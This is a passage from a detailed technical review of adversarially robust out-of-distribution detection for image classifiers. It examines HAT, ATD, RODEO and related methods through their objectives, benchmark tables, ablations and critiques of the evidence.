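The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is smallest when the network gives the same class probabilities before and after the perturbation. These two terms make up an earlier method called TRADES. HAT adds the third term, which uses a "helper" image $\tilde x$ that lies in the same direction from the original as the perturbed image, but twice as far away. Its label $\tilde y$ is the class that an ordinary, non-robust network predicts for $x^*$.

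Suppose a perturbation of 8/255 makes the ordinary network classify a cat as a dog. The second term trains the new network to still output "cat" at 8/255, and the third trains it to output "dog" at 16/255. The new network can do both only if the border lies between those two points, so the margin in that direction is large enough but not much larger. If the ordinary network still outputs "cat" at 8/255, the helper image is also labelled "cat" and doesn't pull the border in.

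HAT therefore trains two networks. The CIFAR-10 commands in Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's *Helper-based Adversarial Training* train an ordinary ResNet-18 for 50 epochs to supply the helper labels, then train a second ResNet-18 with HAT for another 50, with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The second network correctly classifies 84.9% of test images when they are clean and 49.1% under attack at 8/255. A larger network with extra training data reaches 91.5% and 62.8%. On CIFAR-100, a large network that also trained on artificial images reaches only 62.2% and 31.2%. According to *HALO*, HAT balances clean and adversarial accuracy better than TRADES, with similar accuracy under attack and a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

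Azizmalayeri and colleagues wanted this balance because a more accurate classifier tends to be a better outlier detector. Even the better CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than a third of images under attack, so perturbations can still move its "robust features" far enough to change the label. An extractor like this doesn't make a discriminator robust by itself, which is a good reason to run the training attacks through both together.

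HAT also trains only on the closed set, so a perturbation of the same size may move the features of a flower or a plate of food much more than those of a cat. ATD partly makes up for this by attacking the Food-101 images. The discriminator then trains on the features of perturbed outliers, at least for food, though the extractor's features don't become any more stable.

### Architecture and settings

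The generator and discriminator follow DCGAN, a simple convolutional design for GANs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained them for 20 epochs using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. This took five hours on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 2060 Super, after about nine hours of training for the extractor. They considered the training time manageable even for larger datasets.

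Like Kong and Ramanan, they selected the best discriminator using validation outliers, which were SVHN house numbers. SVHN isn't one of the eight test datasets in their average, so the selection doesn't use the test outliers. MNIST is less independent of the validation data, though, because a discriminator chosen for rejecting photographed digits may also be good at rejecting handwritten ones.

ATD also scores images in test mode, which avoids the batch problem in OpenGAN.

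Food-101 is a much narrower source of outliers than the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset used by ALOE and ATOM. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's training works only when the training outliers closely resemble those that appear later, and that such a close match is rare. ATD is meant to rely less on real outliers, using them to stabilise training while the generator supplies the variety.

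### From images to features

The paper arrives at this design in stages. The first version generates images, has no extractor and trains on no real outliers:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[\log \min_{\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D(x^*)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right].$$

Azizmalayeri and colleagues expected that perturbing the in-distribution images in this version would make the discriminator's task harder, so the generator could fool it easily without producing a wide range of outliers. The formula suggests why, since it requires the discriminator to give a high output to every image within 8/255 of a training image, including any generated image that falls in that range.

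*Rob-GAN* (2019), which Azizmalayeri and colleagues cite, describes an earlier method in which an attacker perturbs the real images and the discriminator trains on these and on generated images, as in the first version of ATD. The paper reports that the attack made GAN training converge faster and led to better generators, but it judged them by image quality. A generator can make excellent images and still cover few kinds of outlier, so this account differs from that of Azizmalayeri and colleagues without strictly contradicting it.

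ATD's generator produces features, as in the feature version of OpenGAN. Azizmalayeri and colleagues expected this easier task to bring the generator closer to the ideal one, which in their view covers a broad range of outliers. The method therefore also needs an extractor to turn real images into features, preferably a robust one because those images can be attacked. Finally, the method adds real outliers to stabilise the training.

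Making the generator's task easier is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the expected benefit, because the generator's loss doesn't reward variety among outliers. A perfect generator would only copy the closed set in OpenGAN, or the features of perturbed closed-set images in ATD. ATD's generator may fall short of that in a useful way, but this would have to be tested, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not measure how varied its output is.

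### An example in two dimensions

To illustrate what each attack does in training, Azizmalayeri and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of the problem. The in-distribution data are points in a few rectangles, and the real outliers are points in a separate region to the right of them. Random points across the plane stand in for the generated outliers. Only the random points change from epoch to epoch, as a generator's output would. A small network learns to separate the in-distribution points from the rest, and a training attack may move a point by up to 1 unit.

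They then varied which groups the attack moved and plotted the resulting boundary between "in" and "out":

| Groups attacked in training | Resulting boundary |
|---|---|
| None | Separates the groups accurately |
| In-distribution points | Further from the in-distribution points, but less so on the side with the real outliers |
| Real outliers | Closer to the in-distribution points on the side with the real outliers |
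| Generated points | No added robustness for outliers |
| In-distribution points and real outliers, as in ATD | Further from the in-distribution points on the sides without real outliers |
| All three | No change from the row above |

Moving the boundary away from in-distribution points protects them, because an attacker has to move them further to get them rejected, but it also brings the boundary closer to any outliers beyond it. If an in-distribution point and an outlier are 1.5 units apart, no boundary can be at least 1 unit from both, so no detector can protect both against an attack with a budget of 1. Training then has to favour one of them, and $\alpha$ influences which. Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that $\alpha$ must be chosen carefully, because attacking the real outliers slightly improved robustness on outliers and could reduce it on the closed set.

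They also ran a configuration without any outliers. They treated each rectangle as a separate class, trained the network to classify them with ordinary adversarial training, and counted an input as in-distribution if its maximum softmax probability exceeded a threshold. The resulting regions were less suitable for robust detection than ATD's, which they attributed to the missing outliers.

The example most clearly shows the conflict between protecting in-distribution points and protecting outliers. It is much weaker evidence about generated outliers, because it has no generator. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that attacking the generated points didn't help because these points keep changing, so the network never satisfies the adversarial objective on any particular set of them. A simpler explanation may be that the random points already cover the plane, so moving one by a unit usually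 puts it where another random point will land anyway. An attack would then add little information, however stable the points are.

That wouldn't carry over to the real method. Dividing each side of a square into ten gives 100 cells, which a few thousand random points easily fill. Doing the same in a 512-dimensional feature space, like OpenGAN's, gives $10^{512}$ cells, and no generator can produce points in more than a tiny fraction of them. An attack could therefore easily move a point to a region that no unperturbed generated point would reach.

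### "Naturally adversarial" outliers

The main argument for leaving generated outliers unperturbed is that the generator is already trained to deceive the discriminator. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that its samples are therefore "naturally adversarial examples" and need no further attack. They also hoped that using these samples would make the discriminator robust to attacks on outliers in general.

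A perturbed outlier and a generated one have the same effect on the objective, since both raise the discriminator's output on something it should reject. But an attacker with a picture of a flower can reach only the features of images within 8/255 of that flower, while the generator may produce a vector that no flower, perturbed or not, could give, or even one that corresponds to no image. In a standard ResNet, for example, the features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a vector with a negative entry can't come from any image. A generator would probably learn to avoid negative entries, but its loss doesn't push it towards the features that an attacker can reach from a flower.

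The generator's samples may also be weaker than an attacker's. In ATD's training step, PGD takes ten steps against the current discriminator to find a damaging perturbation for each image separately. The generator instead minimises an average over all its random inputs, and has to keep up with a discriminator that is also changing. Kong and Ramanan's experiments suggest that the generator can fall well behind and produce samples that aren't usefully adversarial, because most of their OpenGAN-0 checkpoints easily separated the generated samples from the closed set.

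Generated outliers could still give some protection if the generator happened to cover the region around the closed set's features well. The discriminator would then learn to give low outputs throughout that region, and would reject a perturbed flower whose features landed there, however the attacker had changed the pixels. Testing this would require training a discriminator on generated outliers alone and then attacking it with perturbed real outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not run that experiment with ATD. Its training already includes perturbed Food-101 images, so any robustness it has to attacks on outliers could come from those.

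Generated outliers are a poor substitute for perturbed ones, but whether training should also perturb the generated outliers is a separate question. Doing so in ATD raises a difficulty that the paper doesn't discuss. Generated feature vectors have no pixels, so the budget of 8/255 doesn't apply to them, and a new budget would have to be chosen in feature space. If it were too small, it would allow less movement than an attack on a real image can cause. If it were too large, it could move generated vectors into the middle of the closed set's features, and the discriminator would learn to reject closed-set images, such as those of cats.

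The pixel budget does apply in the version of ATD that generates images, where Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking the generated images made the detector slightly less robust. They attribute this to the instability of GAN training, since attacking the generator's output adds another source of change during training. That explanation is plausible for a GAN but gives little reason to expect the same effect with outliers from a more stable source, and some 2025 methods do attack synthetic outliers.

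## What the discriminator's experiments show, 2022

ATD withstood the end-to-end attack much better than the earlier defences. With CIFAR-10 as the closed set, its AUROC stayed at 0.693 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed both in-distribution images and outliers by 8/255. No earlier detector had passed 0.415 in that setting. These are ATD's averages over the outlier datasets:

| Closed set | Budget | Clean | In | Out | In-and-Out | Best earlier detector, In-and-Out |
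|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 | 0.415 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 | 0.363 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 0.877 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.742 | 0.596 |
| TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 0.883 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.635 | 0.309 |

ATD is somewhat less accurate on clean images than the best undefended detectors, which reached 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and 0.958 on CIFAR-100 but collapsed under attack.

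The TinyImageNet result is surprisingly good, given that even robust classification is weak on that dataset. But the perturbation budget was only 4/255, and the outliers were easier because TinyImageNet can't be an outlier set when it is the closed set. It is the hardest of the eight outlier sets for both CIFAR detectors, so the average leaves out the hardest case.

ATD's lead also depends on which images the attacker perturbs. ATOM, the 2020 method that mines hard outliers and never perturbs in-distribution images, was built for the "Out" setting. With CIFAR-100 as the closed set, ATOM scored 0.728 in that setting, close to ATD's 0.739, and 0.925 on clean images, against ATD's 0.877. ATD's advantage was in the "In" setting, where ATOM scored 0.089. On CIFAR-10, ATD was far ahead in all three attacked settings. ATOM's 0.728 may be too high, though, because the attack used a single starting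 point, and Meinke and colleagues had found that attacks on ATOM need a more thorough search.

### Could a stronger attack do more damage?

In one of several checks on ATD's scores under attack, Azizmalayeri and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100. ATD's scores settled after 50 steps, while those of HAT and OSAD settled after ten. They therefore used 100 steps against ATD in the main test and ten against the baselines, so ATD's lead doesn't come from an easier attack. The check makes it unlikely that PGD stopped too early, but it doesn't rule out that every run from the same starting point gets stuck in the same place.

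AutoAttack is a better test than PGD of whether ATD is robust. It runs four attacks on each batch and keeps the perturbation that causes the greatest loss. One of them, Square Attack, needs no gradients because it changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that work. If ATD had withstood PGD only because its gradients were zero or misleading, Square Attack should have found perturbations that PGD missed. But the "In-and-Out" AUROC fell only from 0.693 to 0.688 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.553 to 0.545 on CIFAR-100, and the one-sided scores fell by at most 0.005.

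AutoAttack was designed to change a classifier's label, so it may be less effective at changing a detection score. The small drops are still good evidence that 100-step PGD missed few effective perturbations.

A third check used transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and applies it to another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used seven of the earlier detectors as source models and chose single-step gradient attacks because these often transfer better than longer ones. On CIFAR-10, ATD's "In-and-Out" AUROC stayed between 0.865 and 0.928. The most damaging perturbations came from HAT with OpenMax. ATD's own extractor is also a HAT network, so it probably shares some of the same weaknesses.

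The transferred attacks did much less damage than the direct one. If they had done more, that would have suggested that ATD's gradients were misleading the direct attack. However, a single-step attack is weak, so the result doesn't show that ATD is safe from a determined attacker without access to its weights, who could train a copy of ATD and run 100 steps on that.

They also repeated the comparison that had exposed OSAD, attacking ATD's classifier and its detection score separately:

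| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 62.2% | 0.918 |
| Detection score | 84.7% | 0.837 |

As with OSAD, each attack mainly reduced performance on the task it targeted. ATD's main results come from attacks on the detection score, so they avoid the mistake that made OSAD look robust. The 62.2% is well above the 49.1% that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reported for a ResNet-18 trained with HAT. Either the extractor was a stronger HAT network or this attack on the classifier was weaker than theirs.

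All these tests took fairly little compute. Training the discriminator took five hours on a graphics card, and evaluating ATD took 2.75 hours on the same card. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance took about five times as long to evaluate as ATD, because they first have to fit a distribution to each class.

### Near and far outliers

The average of 0.693 covers eight outlier datasets that vary widely in difficulty. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 detector with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, but left that result out of the average. The table below compares ATD with HAT using OpenMax, the strongest earlier defence on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show results under the "In-and-Out" attack at 8/255.

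| Outliers | ATD, clean | ATD, attacked | HAT, attacked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.997 | 0.937 | 0.441 | 0.496 |
| MNIST | 0.988 | 0.902 | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| Birds | 0.936 | 0.690 | 0.320 | 0.370 |
| iSUN | 0.948 | 0.668 | 0.435 | 0.233 |
| LSUN | 0.960 | 0.690 | 0.458 | 0.232 |
| COIL-100 | 0.908 | 0.581 | 0.367 | 0.214 |
| Places365 | 0.925 | 0.607 | 0.438 | 0.169 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.880 | 0.470 | 0.406 | 0.064 |
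| CIFAR-100 | 0.820 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.012 |

ATD's advantage is very large on flowers and digits but almost disappears on CIFAR-100. The results are similar under one-sided attacks. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, ATD scored 0.580 and HAT 0.579 for "In", and ATD scored 0.641 and HAT 0.606 for "Out". HAT has no generator and does not train on outliers, so neither addition helped much with near outliers.

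Including CIFAR-100 would lower ATD's average only from 0.693 to 0.658, because it would be only one of nine datasets. An average over mostly far outliers is therefore a poor measure of how ATD would handle near ones.

ATD did worse when the two datasets were swapped. With CIFAR-100 as the closed set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it scored 0.575 on clean images, 0.320 for "In", 0.322 for "Out" and 0.138 for "In-and-Out". It could barely recognise these outliers even without an attack. An undefended vision transformer with the relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.948 on the same clean images. The transformer also scored higher than ATD under one-sided attacks, with 0.386 for "In" and 0.485 for "Out", although the attacks on it used only ten steps and more might have lowered its scores. ATD scored higher only under "In-and-Out" attacks, which perturb both sides and reduced the transformer's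 score to 0.058.

The CIFAR-100 average of 0.553 is also above chance only because of three far sets. Under the two-sided attack, ATD scored 0.863 on MNIST, 0.801 on flowers and 0.662 on birds. It scored below 0.5 on each of the other five sets.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded from these breakdowns that ATD is more robust than the other methods even on individual datasets. This is mostly right, but there are exceptions besides the vision transformer. With CIFAR-100 as the closed set, HAT scored higher than ATD on MNIST in every setting, including the two-sided attack (0.943 to 0.863). With CIFAR-10 as the closed set, ALOE withstood attacks on in-distribution images better than ATD when the outliers were scenes from LSUN (0.936 to 0.861) or iSUN (0.922 to 0.840).

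The bird photographs were HAT's hardest clean outliers, as one would expect given that CIFAR-10 has a bird class. But ATD reached a clean AUROC of 0.936 on them, so it must have detected some other difference between the datasets, perhaps in the backgrounds, the framing or how the photographs were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

Training on Food-101 may have encouraged this. Its photographs, like those in the bird and flower datasets, were originally much larger than CIFAR images, so a discriminator could learn to reject pictures that look shrunk. CIFAR-100 would then be hard to detect because its images come from the same collection as CIFAR-10 and went through similar processing. The five flower classes in CIFAR-100 could be used to test this. If ATD detects the flower dataset almost perfectly but misses the roses and tulips in CIFAR-100, it is responding largely to image style.

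A detector that responds to style is still useful when the outliers come from another camera or source, but it offers less protection against an unfamiliar object in a familiar setting, such as a stroller on an ordinary street.

### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts of ATD matter, Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they removed or changed some parts and repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

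| Extractor | Discriminator trained on attacked images | Generated outliers also attacked | Clean | In | Out | In-and-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
| HAT | No | No | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.511 |
| None | Yes | Yes | 0.916 | 0.776 | 0.758 | 0.546 |
| None | Yes | No | 0.923 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.560 |
| HAT (full ATD) | Yes | No | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

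With a standard feature extractor, adversarially training the discriminator did not make detection robust to attack, presumably because an attacker could still make the features of an outlier, such as a flower, match those of an in-distribution image, such as a cat. It even hurt detection on clean images, probably because the discriminator had to learn from perturbed images of cats and of food, the training outliers, whose features overlapped.

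With the HAT extractor, a discriminator trained on clean images reached 0.511, compared with 0.415 for HAT with OpenMax. If both used the same HAT network, about a third of ATD's total gain of 0.278 came from replacing OpenMax with a discriminator trained on real and generated outliers. The other two thirds came from attacking the discriminator's training images, which lowered the AUROC on clean images only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.943.

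The two versions without an extractor generate whole images, and their discriminator works directly on pixels. Adversarial training updates all of the discriminator's weights, so it can learn its own robust features. The better version reached an AUROC of 0.560, higher than the HAT extractor with an ordinary discriminator and every earlier defence. OpenGAN's pixel version, which has neither a robust extractor nor adversarial training, scored 0.000. Adversarial training of the extractor and of the discriminator thus seem to be partial substitutes. Either one alone gives an AUROC slightly above 0.5, and together they give 0.693.

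The only robust extractor tested was trained with HAT, so the ablation does not show whether HAT's better balance between clean and adversarial accuracy matters or whether ordinary adversarial training would produce equally useful features.

### A gap of 0.014

The advice not to attack generated outliers depends on comparing the two versions without an extractor. Attacking the generated images lowered the "In-and-Out" AUROC from 0.560 to 0.546 and the other three scores by 0.007 to 0.013. Azizmalayeri and colleagues took this to confirm that the extra attack doesn't help.

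The evidence is weak, though. The paper reports one number for each version, without the spread across training runs, and GAN training is unstable enough that two runs of the same method could easily differ by this much. All four scores moved in the same direction, but they aren't independent because they come from the same pair of models. The two-dimensional example adds little, since it has no generator.

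The comparison also concerns generated images, while ATD generates features, so the result may not apply to ATD. The experiments suggest that attacking generated images brings no large benefit in this design, and they provide little evidence that it does harm.

### The missing experiments

The ablation never removes the generator, and it never removes the real outliers alone. It therefore cannot show how much either contributed to ATD's 0.693, even though the generator is the main difference between ATD and adversarial training on real outliers.

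In ATD's objective, setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the generated outliers, and setting $\alpha = 0$ removes Food-101. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported results only for $\alpha = 0.5$, although each additional discriminator would have taken about five hours to train.

With $\alpha = 1$, ATD becomes a binary classifier trained on HAT features to separate perturbed CIFAR-10 images from perturbed pictures of food. If it still scored about 0.69, the generator would be unnecessary. Kong and Ramanan's tests across datasets give some reason to expect a lower score, because adding generated features to real outliers improved detection. However, those tests used a standard extractor, unperturbed images and real outliers sometimes as narrow as MNIST.

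Setting $\alpha = 0$ would test the claim that generated outliers are "naturally adversarial", but the result would have to be compared with a detector trained without outliers. An ordinary discriminator trained that way would learn to accept everything, so the nearest practical comparison is HAT with a score such as OpenMax.

Later work addresses these questions only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey that covers both outliers and adversarial examples, reports that robust detectors trained with outliers generally do better than others because their training included some out-of-distribution data. This compares whole methods, which usually differ in several ways. Experiments with RODEO, a 2024 method for generating training outliers, retrained ATD on other outlier sets, which mainly tests the effect of the choice of real outliers.

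Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used no outliers. They objected that ATD depends on an auxiliary outlier dataset, which they expected would have to be excessively large, and that its GAN-like structure has trouble converging. The objection about size seems unfair, since ATD's outlier dataset, Food-101, has about 100,000 photographs, whereas ATOM draws 400,000 outliers for every epoch. The objection about convergence is more reasonable, given how much OpenGAN's checkpoints varied.

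SaGD trains a classifier on perturbed in-distribution images and arranges its features so that outliers should fall outside the known classes. One part of the network places features on a sphere, pulls each image towards a central point for its class and pushes those points apart. Another part uses hyperbolic space, a curved space well suited to hierarchies such as "animal, dog, terrier". Adversarial training tends to produce a sharp loss, which rises a lot when the weights change slightly. SaGD therefore looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low under small changes, which should make the arrangement of features more stable.

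Li and colleagues reported that SaGD's average AUROC over six outlier datasets was 7.47% higher than ATD's on CIFAR-10 and 10.18% higher on CIFAR-100. They also measured the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, which the ATD paper had not reported. SaGD lowered this share by 14.91% on CIFAR-10 and 17.71% on CIFAR-100. These figures suggest that a robust detector may need neither a generator nor real outliers. However, they average over clean images and five kinds of attack, so they don't show which method does better under the end-to-end attack that ATD was trained to resist. SaGD was trained against an attack on the classifier's output, a kind of attack that had hardly affected ATD's detection.

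### What a robust extractor costs

The ablation makes a good case for a robust extractor, but such a network is also worse at detecting clean outliers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this on a much larger scale in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested 21 detection scores on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. They used outliers from eight datasets and did not attack any of the images.

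Among the adversarially trained networks, classification accuracy and detection fell together as the training budget grew:

| Training budget | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 0.89 |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.86 |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.71 |

Adversarial training narrows the gap between the highest logit and the others, which leaves less signal for scores such as the maximum softmax probability. Those scores depended strongly on accuracy in this range, while scores based on distances between features depended on it less. This is mildly encouraging for ATD, whose discriminator also works on features.

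This partly supports the reason for choosing HAT, that a more accurate classifier should also be a better outlier detector. Krumpl and colleagues found that among networks with up to about 76% accuracy, the level of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, more accurate ones tended to detect outliers better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the relationship turned slightly negative. HAT networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, which puts them in the range where recovering some accuracy should help. But a larger budget changes many things about a network besides its accuracy, and a correlation can't show which of them matters for detection.

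The 21 scores in that study work on finished classifiers, without training on outliers. ATD trains its discriminator on outliers, using pictures of food and generated features. On CIFAR-10 this recovered much of the lost clean performance, raising the average from 0.821 for HAT with OpenMax to 0.943. When the test outliers were CIFAR-100 images, though, the clean AUROC rose only from 0.805 to 0.820, which closed little of the gap to the undefended vision transformer's 0.973. The transformer is a larger network with far more pre-training, so robustness doesn't account for all of that gap.

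## Which outliers to train on: RODEO, 2024

ATD was trained partly on photographs of food as outliers, and ALOE on images scraped broadly from the web. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of training outliers matters. They retrained both methods on several outlier sets and kept everything else the same, using CIFAR-10 as the closed set and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. When they replaced TinyImageNet photographs with SVHN house numbers, MNIST digits or Gaussian noise, detection got much worse for both methods, especially under attack.

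RODEO attributes the drop to distance, since digits and noise look much less like CIFAR-10 than TinyImageNet does. But TinyImageNet also has far more variety than digits, and it shares some classes with CIFAR-100, such as bees and oranges. The experiment shows that the choice of outliers matters a great deal, but it can't separate the effect of nearness from the effects of variety and overlap with the test data.

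The paper describes TinyImageNet as the outlier set that ALOE and ATD normally use, but neither original method trained on it. An "ATD" score in a later paper may therefore come from a different detector than the 2022 original.

### Two theorems about Gaussian clouds

Mirzaei and colleagues support their preference for near and varied outliers with two small theorems. In the first, the in-distribution data form a Gaussian cloud around the origin with standard deviation 1. The test outliers and training outliers form identical clouds centred at $a$ and $a'$, respectively. The best boundary for separating the in-distribution data from the training outliers is straight and lies halfway between their clouds, at distance $\|a'\|/2$ from the origin.

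At test time, an attacker may move any point by up to $\epsilon$ in a straight line. If $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the two error rates add up to

$$\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\right)\right] + \left[1-\Phi\left(\|a\|\cos\theta-\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\right)\right].$$

The first bracket is the share of in-distribution points the detector rejects, and the second is the share of outliers it accepts. Each depends on the distance from the cloud's centre to the boundary, minus the distance the attacker can cover. According to the theorem, for a fixed angle and a small budget, the sum grows as the training outliers move further away, provided they start at least as far out as the test outliers.

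Suppose the test outliers are at distance 4, the angle is 0 and the budget is 0.5. The sum is 0.134 when the training outliers are also at distance 4, and 0.315 when they are at distance 6. Half of the test points are of each kind, so the detector's overall error is half the sum:

| Distance of training outliers | Distance of boundary | In-distribution points rejected | Outliers accepted | Overall error | Overall error without an attacker |
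|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.309 | 0.157 | 0.080 |

Training on distant outliers leaves the boundary too far out, so many test outliers fall on the wrong side of it. An attack makes this worse, but it happens even without one, as the last column shows. The theorem describes a general problem with outlier exposure.

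The theorem doesn't cover the first row, where the training outliers are nearer than the test outliers. The boundary there is too close to the in-distribution data, and the error is the same as at distance 6. In this example, training outliers work best when they match the test outliers. Training on near outliers makes sense if the expected outliers are also near, or if the hard cases matter most.

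The second theorem concerns the variety of the training outliers. The clouds shrink almost to points, and the test outliers may lie in any direction at a known distance $\alpha$ from the origin. Suppose the training outliers all sit at one point to the right. The detector learns a boundary on the right and accepts everything to the left of it. If the test outliers are on the opposite side, it accepts all of them along with the in-distribution points, for an error of 50%. If the training outliers instead cover the whole sphere of radius $\alpha$, the best boundary is a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$, and the error is 0 wherever the test outliers are.

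This theorem has no attacker, but its result would still hold against perturbations smaller than $\alpha/2$, because every point is that far from the spherical boundary. The assumption that the training outliers cover the whole sphere is harder to satisfy. Images have far too many dimensions for that, as did ATD's generated features, so a practical method has to choose which directions to cover.

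### From a cat to a near outlier

RODEO makes this choice with words. It uses the names of the closed-set classes to find related concepts, then turns closed-set images into pictures of those concepts. For the class "cat", it works like this:

1. Look up the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "cat" in Word2Vec, a model that represents words as vectors and places words with similar uses close together. The paper's example leads from "cat" to "dog", "monkey" and "elephant".
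2. Remove words that mean nearly the same as "cat". CLIP, the model that compares images with text, turns each word into a vector, and RODEO drops any word closer to "cat" than two ImageNet labels are to each other on average. Of the remaining words, those more similar to "cat" have a higher chance of selection.
3. Add descriptions of damage to the list. There are 14 of them, such as "a photo of a broken X" and "a photo of X with a scratch", with the class name in place of X. The list also gets the label "others".
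4. Take a photograph of a cat and add noise to it. Then let a diffusion model remove the noise while CLIP steers the result towards one of the descriptions, such as "dog".
5. Discard the new image if it still matches "cat" too well according to CLIP.
6. Train a classifier on the cats and the new images, with adversarial perturbations on both.

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. It normally starts from pure noise, so its images need not resemble the closed set. RODEO starts from an image of a cat with noise added, so the result keeps some of the original's composition and style. RODEO chooses the amount of noise at random, between 30% and 60% of the full schedule of 1,000 steps. More noise allows greater changes to the image, so varying the amount makes the outliers more varied.

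At step $t$, let $x_t$ be the noisy image, $c$ the target description, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the diffusion model's own mean and covariance for the next image. RODEO draws the next image from

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\left[E_I(x_t)\cdot E_T(c)\right],\; \Sigma\right),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to make the picture match "dog" better, and $s$ sets how strongly to follow it. The public CLIP model learned from clean images and gives poor guidance on noisy ones, so Mirzaei and colleagues used a smaller version trained on noisy images. The version they chose comes with GLIDE, their image generator, which trained on 67 million examples.

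The final step is ordinary adversarial training on the in-distribution and generated images together. As in ATOM, the outliers get an extra class, number $K+1$. The output for this class is the detection score, and a high score marks an image as out-of-distribution. Unlike ATOM, RODEO perturbs the in-distribution images too, using ten PGD steps. Unlike ATD, it trains the whole network instead of building on a fixed feature extractor.

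Azizmalayeri and colleagues got poor results from attacking generated images, which they blamed on GAN instability. RODEO avoids that instability by generating all its outliers before it trains the classifier, and it attacks them with good results. But Mirzaei and colleagues didn't test a version that attacks only the closed set, so we don't know how much attacking the outliers contributes.

RODEO also reports results for a version without adversarial training. This version often outperformed the full method on clean images. In the test where a single CIFAR-10 class forms the closed set, its AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.874 for the full method. Under attack, its AUROC was 0.000 on every dataset tested.

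Generating the outliers adds a modest amount of computing time. The generator makes about 10,000 small images or 1,000 large ones in an hour on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Training the detector then takes about 16 hours when a whole dataset such as CIFAR-10 is the closed set.

### Results in three settings

Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO in three settings. In the first, one class of a dataset is the closed set and the other classes are the outliers. In the second, a random 60% of the classes form the closed set and the rest are outliers. In the third, the outliers come from other datasets, as in most of the ATD experiments.

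All attacks perturbed both the in-distribution images and the outliers, by up to 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones, such as medical scans. The main attack used 1,000 PGD steps and ten random restarts. The paper also reports results under AutoAttack, without the parts that need a model with at least three outputs, and under Adaptive Auto Attack, which adjusts its starting points and number of steps to the model.

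| Closed set | Outliers | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | Best earlier method, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, mean of 11 datasets | Other classes | 0.837 | 0.635 | 0.638 | 0.626 | 0.317 (PrincipaLS) |
| 60% of MNIST classes | Other classes | 0.972 | 0.850 | 0.864 | 0.841 | 0.565 (ATD) |
| 60% of CIFAR-10 classes | Other classes | 0.796 | 0.627 | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.324 (ATD) |
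| 60% of CIFAR-100 classes | Other classes | 0.641 | 0.353 | 0.369 | 0.354 | 0.361 (ATD) |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine datasets | 0.932 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.649 (ATD) |
| CIFAR-100 | Nine datasets | 0.881 | 0.647 | 0.653 | 0.632 | 0.490 (ATD) |

The three attacks give similar results, and the many restarts address the main weakness of the attack on ATD, its single starting point. RODEO's measured robustness is therefore unlikely to be due to a weak attack.

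The largest improvements are in the first two settings. On single classes, RODEO's mean attacked AUROC is twice that of PrincipaLS, a defence that trains on one class without outliers. That mean includes two failures, 0.149 on MVTec-AD (photographs of industrial products, some defective) and 0.338 on SVHN. PrincipaLS did better on MVTec-AD, reaching 0.240.

ATD did surprisingly badly on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, with a clean AUROC of 0.490. This fits the suspicion that ATD mostly detects differences in image style, since the held-out classes come from the same dataset as the closed set. ALOE did almost as badly, at 0.524, so ATD could also have been a poor fit for the new setup.

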